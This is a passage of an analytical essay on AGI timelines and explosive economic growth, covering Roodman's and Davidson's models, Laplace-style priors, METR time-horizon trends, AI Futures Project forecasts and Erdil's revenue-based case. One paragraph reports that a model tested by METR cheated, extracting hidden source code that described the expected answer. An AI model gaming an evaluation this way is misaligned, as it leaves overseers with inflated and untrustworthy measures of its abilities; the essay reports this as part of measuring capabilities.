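All these models rely on figures for the distant past that are close to guesses. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between the few dates before 1500 for which he has estimates, he assumes that income moved in step with population. The population figures are uncertain too, and he cites error ranges of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Raising or lowering every estimate in line with these ranges moves his median date only to 2043 or 2050. But growth rates depend on the differences between successive estimates, and this test moves all the estimates in the same direction. It therefore does little to show what happens if the estimate for one century is too high and the next too low.

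In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not used before. The best-grounded ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits at least as well. He also thinks that Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

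Garfinkel mainly disputes the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that B only has to be above zero for growth to accelerate towards infinity, and that his own estimate is 0.55. This answers a narrow version of the criticism but not the complaint about the data, because Roodman's estimate uses many of the same population figures.

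A longer reply in the same discussion partly accepts that complaint. Its author agrees that the apparent acceleration after the year 1 could disappear if the population estimate for that year is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the real errors could easily be larger. He still prefers a continuous curve. A series of three exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit much better before anyone prefers it, and he thinks it fits the reliable data since 1500 badly because growth rose gradually in that period. He also points out that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of traditional stories about history, which are no more rigorous than the population figures. He concedes, however, that the slowdown of recent decades is surprising if growth accelerates continuously.

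*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, which seems about right for the period before 1960. The smooth accelerating curve fits the period since then poorly, and the data for that period are much better.

If long-run growth followed one smooth curve, it should already be accelerating again, with or without AGI. If it moved in jumps, another jump would need its own cause, and AGI is an obvious candidate. The base rate of jumps depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of world output. Two jumps in ten thousand years is about one chance in 500 per decade. But in Hanson's model, the farming era lasted fewer than eight doublings and the industrial era has already lasted more than nine, so counting in doublings makes another jump seem due. With only two cases, we have no good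 way to choose between the units.

### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson's case for explosive growth starts from the fact that extra output no longer leads to more people, because richer parents choose to have fewer children. If AI systems could replace human workers very effectively, both in producing goods and in research, extra output could instead pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Davidson argues that since the earlier loop between output and population made growth accelerate, we should by default expect the new one to do so too.

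The argument holds only if AI can do nearly everything people do, because bottleneck tasks could otherwise slow the loop. Research must also remain productive enough as ideas get harder to find. Davidson accepts that both conditions could fail, and he takes seriously the objection that no part of the economy has yet shown explosive growth. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. For the near future, he gives more weight to the steady record because its data are more recent and better. The further ahead he forecasts, the more weight he gives the longer record.

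The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such an explosion in economic statistics. If computers and other capital were replacing labour quickly enough to cause one, capital's share of income should be growing and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity, a point at which growth accelerates without limit, was not near. His work predates today's AI systems, but the near-zero TFP growth in the year to early 2026 is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

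Tests of this kind might also give very little warning of a jump in growth. The longer reply to Garfinkel describes a scenario in which an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two and adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up 10% of the total. At the same speed, it would have added only about half a point when it made up 1% of the economy. Growing from 1% to 10% takes a little over three doublings, or roughly three to seven years. An extra half point is well within the ordinary variation in growth, so the statistics could look normal until a few years before the boom.

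In the consistency rule, the long record mainly supports a higher probability of fast growth if AGI arrives. Growth has changed by large factors before, and the record suggests a mechanism that AGI could restart. The record offers much less support for fast growth without AGI, because the old mechanism stopped when families became smaller. It contains no information about when anyone will build AGI, so Roodman's 2047 should not count as independent support for AGI near mid-century.

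## Base rates for the arrival of AGI

To apply the consistency rule, we need a probability that AGI arrives by some date. The ordinary base rate can't be the right one. It is zero because nobody has built AGI, and the same method would have given powered flight a probability of zero in 1902, the year before the first successful airplane flight.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better method. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of success, q. Laplace treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then used the observed results to update the probability of each value.

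If the chance of success is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. Averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m also fail is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

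m / (n + m + 1).

AI researchers usually date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a trial, 70 have failed, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or 12.3%, chance of AGI in the next ten years, by 2036.

The weakness of this calculation is its starting point. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. A probability that starts far too high will still be too high after 70 years of failure, though by less.

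### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson replaces the 50% with a starting chance based on evidence, which he calls the first-trial probability, p. Small values of q now get more weight than large ones, in proportion to (1 − q)^(b−1), where b = 1/p − 1. This makes the average value of q equal to p. The chance of n failures in a row becomes b/(b + n), and the same division as before gives the chance of success in the next m trials:

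m / (b + n + m).

Laplace's rule is the case where p = 1/2 and b = 1. In effect, b is the number of failed years we add to the record before research begins. In 1956, the chance of success within b years would have been 50%. With p = 1/300, b is 299, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. They don't need to be able to do physical work. Davidson made his estimates from the end of 2020, when 64 years of AI research had not produced AGI and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The last column of the table applies the formula from today's date.

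| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after 64 failed years | AGI by 2036, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson prefers values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. At 1/300, almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years left. The six extra failures account for less than 0.1 percentage points.

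Decades of failed attempts to build AGI are weaker evidence against its early arrival than is commonly argued. Someone who initially gave AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the next year would have put the chance of 70 years of failure at 81%, so those failures should lower their estimate for the next year only to 1/370. Someone who started at 1/2 would have put the chance of such a long failure at 1 in 71, and should change their mind a great deal. A very low probability of AGI by 2036 therefore has to come mostly from believing initially that AGI was extremely hard.

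### Counting research effort and computing power

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few researchers with slow machines, so it seems wrong to give it the same weight as a year now. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He uses percentages because ideas get harder to find, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 should produce roughly as much progress as going from one million to two million.

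If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as normal, which was the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, close to the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. Each year of AI research then counts as ln 1.11 / ln 1.043, or about 2.5 normal years. The 70 failed years become 174 and the next ten become 25, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5%. That is nearly double the figure for calendar years. The growth rate is uncertain, since the sources Davidson looked at ranged from 3% to 21%.

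His third method counts each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He starts with the amount one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion, and developing the largest system, GPT-3, had taken about $4.6 million worth. Together these changes amount to about 59 doublings of computing power. He expected another 11 doublings by 2036 if spending on the largest system reached $100 million, and 21 if it reached $100 billion.

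To turn doublings into a probability, he needs to know how much computing is worth compared with research. He uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of image-recognition performance 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half doublings. Researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computing. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

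He raises his central estimate to 15% after comparing AI systems with biology, using estimates of the computation in 30 years of human brain activity and in all of animal evolution. He admits that these comparisons are speculative and that he doesn't literally believe any of them. The table gives his estimates for AGI by 2036, as of 2021.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
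|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combines the three methods, with an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible. He adjusts the weights according to how well each method predicted the failure to develop AGI so far. Suppose someone in 1956 had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The first gives a 61% chance of no AGI by 2020 and the second gives 94%, so by 2020 the weights should be 39% on the first and 61% on the second.

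His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Since it didn't arrive, 4.6% is the better figure to use now, though it still depends on forecasts made in 2021 about computing costs and spending.

### What the calculation leaves out

Davidson asks when someone should expect AGI if they have been in isolation since 1956 and have heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI does not exist yet. This person doesn't know whether today's best AI system can barely play draughts or can do most office work, or how quickly AI systems are improving. Many forecasters consider current capabilities and the rate of improvement the most important evidence.

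The result is therefore a starting point, which we can adjust using Bayes' rule. We convert the probability to odds, then multiply by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. A forecast that starts at 2.6% reaches even odds if this factor is about 37, while one that starts at Laplace's 12.3% needs a factor of only about 7. If two people start from these probabilities and agree that the evidence favours early AGI by a factor of 10, the first ends at 21% and the second at 58%.

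A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the semi-informative priors approach "useless", arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Treating research as a series of separate attempts, each with the same chance of success, is unrealistic. AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970 because so much had to be developed first.

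Davidson tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI needs several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same. His 4.2% rises to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because AGI becomes less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. These figures assume we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If we start from Laplace's rule and know that two independent achievements are missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 as of 2020 falls from 20% to 4%. With three missing, it falls to 0.8%. The objection to separate trials therefore matters little if we ignore the state of AI, but it can matter more than anything else in the calculation if we take that into account.

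### Comparisons with other research and technology

Davidson gets the value of p from four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each value of p, with 70 failed years and ten future years.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | 11 successes, taking a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6% to 7.8% |
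| Major technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | About 10, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | 2 in all of history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but its 11 cases are all successes. A list that included failures would show a longer, perhaps much longer, typical wait. He tries to correct for this with a cautious figure of 1/300, which gives AI research a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years. The size of the correction is a matter of judgement.

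The second class is a check on the method. If we gave every technology researchers are now pursuing a high chance of success, we would have to expect several great breakthroughs each decade, more than history supports. The third class quantifies the suspicion that AGI would change too much to be believable. It depends on just two events, and Davidson accepts that perhaps no event has been as important as AGI would be. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they resemble AGI least.

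None of the four arguments supports a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, and none gives a strong reason to put the chance far below 1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Davidson calls all four weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

AGI might also arrive early if progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for past jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

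Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In 12 trends (32%), a jump of more than a hundred years also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

The 32% is too high for technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps. They began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate count, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass a stricter test, which would lower the share to 8%.

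Both counts also cover long stretches of history. AI Impacts' yearly rate is more useful for forecasting the next decade. Each trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one per decade. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition around 2012, when a program called AlexNet greatly reduced the error rate, but the trend before AlexNet is based on only two years of data.

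This is modest evidence against AGI arriving as a sudden surprise. It does little to narrow down the date, because fast enough steady progress could also lead to AGI within ten years.

### The record of failed predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were much like the newer ones.

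If people always predict that AGI is about twenty years away, their predictions give us no information about when it will arrive. But the 100% failure rate among predictions that have come due isn't evidence that AGI is impossible, because until AGI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, even if AGI is only a year away. The failures also aren't independent, since a hundred people who predicted AGI by 1985 were all wrong about the same event.

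A fairer count uses separate twenty-year periods, three of which have passed since Simon's forecast without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/5 chance of AGI in the next twenty years. Counting every year since 1956 gives 20/91, or 22%, and with p = 1/300 the chance is 5%. The record therefore justifies doubt about a confident forecast of AGI within twenty years, but it does not justify dismissing the idea as absurd.

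Recent forecasts have also stopped putting AGI a constant number of years away, which would require the predicted date to move one year later every year. Sarma and colleagues report that the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median a year before. The predicted wait fell from 38 years to 24. This is evidence against the idea that AGI is always the same distance away, but it doesn't make the 2047 date reliable. The median could easily move again after such a large shift, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts to test its accuracy.

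People often object to this record that the early predictors had no chance of being right, because their computers were far too weak. Davidson estimates that $1 billion was first enough to buy a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain around 2000. If only the years since then count, there are 26 failures instead of 70. With p = 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 7.8% to 11.8%. With p = 1/300, it rises only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because the early failures had hardly lowered the estimate of someone who expected a long wait.

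The reply is therefore stronger as an argument about the present than as a reason to discount past failures. More computing power and more capable systems could make success more likely in each coming year than in any past year. The count of computing power captures part of this, but capability has to be treated as separate evidence. Brain-scale computing has been affordable for 26 years, so computing power alone was evidently not enough.

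### The choice of reference class

AGI belongs to many classes, and no fact about it settles which one is right. It is an ambitious research goal, a technology that could transform the economy, and an old dream. Reviewers suggested others to Davidson, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. They also suggested the time from first idea to working machine, which for flight runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. A broad class includes many cases that hardly resemble AGI, but narrowing it leaves too few to give a reliable rate.

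The choice of starting date raises the same difficulty. People have always tried to save themselves work, so one could start the count in 5000 BCE. If every year since then has equal weight, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, is about 0.2%, however high the first-trial probability. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and when he weights each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance then rises to 3.1%, not far below the 4.2% he gets by starting in 1956.

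A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of all the people ever interested will live within one doubling time of its arrival. At 11% annual growth, a doubling takes under seven years, so a typical person asking today should assign a 50% chance to AGI arriving within that time. Someone who used this argument with the same growth rate in 1990 would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong.

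Averaging over several reference classes, as Davidson does, limits the effect of a bad choice of class, but choosing the weights also takes judgement. With calendar years as the only class, the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 0.3% with p = 1/3000 to 12.3% with Laplace's rule, a factor of about 40. If a forecaster gives fast growth a 50% chance once AGI arrives, the consistency rule implies that the chance of AGI-driven fast growth is at least about 1 in 600 using the lower figure and 1 in 16 using the higher one.

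## Extrapolating AI's own trends

Davidson's calculation deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years start from those facts. Like official growth forecasters, they extend a past trend, but they use a different series. US income per person doubles about every 35 years, while the length of the software tasks that the best AI models can complete doubles every few months.

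### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

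METR then fits a curve to each model's results. We can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 1/2.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series and 89 days since 2024. The longest horizon on METR's chart in mid-2026 was at least 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching a horizon of one work year would take about seven doublings.

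| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | April 2030 |

All three dates fall well before 2035. They depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point, since if the 16-hour figure is off by a factor of two, each date moves by only one doubling time.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original tasks as taking people between one second and 16 hours. A curve fitted to these tasks is a poor guide to performance on harder ones, so the trend could have slowed or sped up after March 2026 without the change being visible on the chart.

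In November METR published results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

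Simple extrapolation has recently underpredicted AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to that horizon, or passed it, nine months early.

### A steadier series

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number. Its slope has varied less than the doubling time of METR's horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the index at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, reports Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

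A steady slope doesn't give a date for AGI, because no score on the index corresponds to doing all human work. The index is also roughly logarithmic. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds the same number of points. The index therefore rises in a straight line only if computing power, the efficiency of algorithms, or both grow exponentially.

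METR found signs that progress had sped up at Anthropic, where its staff examined internal data from August to October 2026. Anthropic's own index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about test difficulty. METR cautions that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

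Outsiders can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much". OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year shows no comparable jump, although the two companies' indices may measure different things.

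### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
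- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's definition of AGI, and it leaves out physical work.

In August 2026 the group's preferred method started from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

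The starting value is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method underestimated uplift. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

The group repeated the forecast with time horizons and with revenue, and got similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs each time, and they admit they might have leaned towards their existing views. The time-horizon method also requires a judgement about the threshold for automated coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from a three-year horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six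 months. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines again because of METR's report on Anthropic. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

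| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

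These results are not independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's report implied for November. Such a large surprise is a reason to be less confident in the model's next date, which could be too early or too late. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

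The group also compares its AI 2027 scenario with events. In August it estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the first 16 months would have covered 12 months of the scenario, putting the world four months behind. By November, the group thought the speedup of AI research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is one of several measures, and it depends on METR's estimate.

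Some predictions failed. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026, which the group says has not happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted the main points to be their best guesses and expected many details to be wrong. The misses on details therefore matter less. The most important predictions, about AI automating its own development and what follows, are for dates that have not yet arrived.

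### From a benchmark to AGI

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. On METR's curve with b = 1, 80% success requires t/h = 1/4, and 99% requires t/h = 1/99. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of four hours at 80% and about ten minutes at 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, and the doubling time is four months, models will reach any given horizon eight months later at 80% success than at 50%, and a little over two years later at 99%.

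METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Their length reflects how long a newcomer would need, and an employee who already knows the project could often finish sooner. In METR's studies, AI did worse on messier tasks, and its results looked substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. Using weaker data, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter would be more than three years behind.

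Models can also raise their scores by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest a much shorter horizon. Between March and autumn 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given AI different tasks as the models improved.

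In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such records with benchmark extrapolations at 80% success. Estimates that use the Epoch index to extend METR's series are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would mean a delay of five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, so the delay would grow too.

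OpenAI's success rates fit a constant delay better. Putting the middle of each range into METR's curve with b = 1 gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.6 to 3.2 hours in autumn. That implies a doubling time of roughly four to five months, close to the benchmark trend. This rough calculation uses only two dates, but it suggests that AI is improving quickly at real research tasks from a much lower starting point.

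Judgement may be a harder obstacle. Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to see. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, so there is no trend to extrapolate. None of these series covers physical work either, so even a 2,000-hour horizon on all of METR's tasks would fall short of AGI by the definition that includes physical work.

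### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks which trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and the share of US income that goes to workers has changed so slowly that extrapolating it would give a timeline of a century or more. He prefers to extrapolate revenue, and chooses Nvidia's because the company sells the chips that much of the AI industry uses and publishes quarterly accounts.

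Erdil's target is the wage bill for remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs in other countries can be done remotely.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a constant amount, about $20 billion in annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil chooses a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, each later one takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as long as the one before, so the seven doublings needed take 26 years.

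He offers the internet as a precedent. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, growing from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

People who expect AGI sooner often rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without many more chips. Erdil doubts this because research is messy and needs experiments and data as well as thought. He also argues that many important software improvements work only at large scale, so they may stop if computing power stops growing. He considers his objections fairly weak, and gives a 10% chance that over the next decade algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles.

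Erdil also expects AI workers to need a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps. Their advantage is smallest on tasks that evolution has made people good at, which computer scientists call Moravec's paradox. He therefore assumes that replacing all remote workers will initially take at least as much computation as those workers' brains perform.

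To estimate when that will be possible, he extends the fall in chip prices for 20 years and assumes spending of $10 trillion a year. This buys about 10²⁶ calculations a second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, or 1/25,000 of that amount. He also estimates that AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to world output per person, and that this had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT.

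Putting this together, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years from 2025, with a 30% chance within ten.

Nvidia has since grown faster than he expected. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reports a 106% rise over the year to July 2026. Annualised revenue therefore rose by almost $200 billion, compared with $80 billion on the straight line. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but growth could still slow later, as it did when the internet boom ended after ten years.

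The $20 trillion target may also be too high. Competition could push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces, so AI might be able to do all remote work long before AI companies earn that much. If AI work cost a tenth of those wages, the target would be $2 trillion, which revenue would reach in 3.3 fewer doublings.

A third reply is that Erdil counts AI systems mainly as replacements for human workers of ordinary ability. Systems that think much faster or better than people could make progress that a larger number of ordinary workers could not. METR's report also bears on his doubts about software, because METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. Erdil expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. But a doubling is still far from the tenfold acceleration he considers unlikely.

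Erdil's timelines have become shorter. In an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, his median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He still expects the economic effects later, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for US growth above 5% at 2055 to 2060.

His position is compatible with official growth forecasts for the next decade, but he sees a 30% chance that remote work will be automated by 2035, in which case growth could be much faster.

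### When AI spending becomes large compared with GDP

AI revenue can grow much faster than the economy only while it is small. OpenAI's annualised revenue is nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), and Anthropic's is more than $65 billion, according to one source (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). These unaudited figures total about $135 billion. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so better figures should follow.

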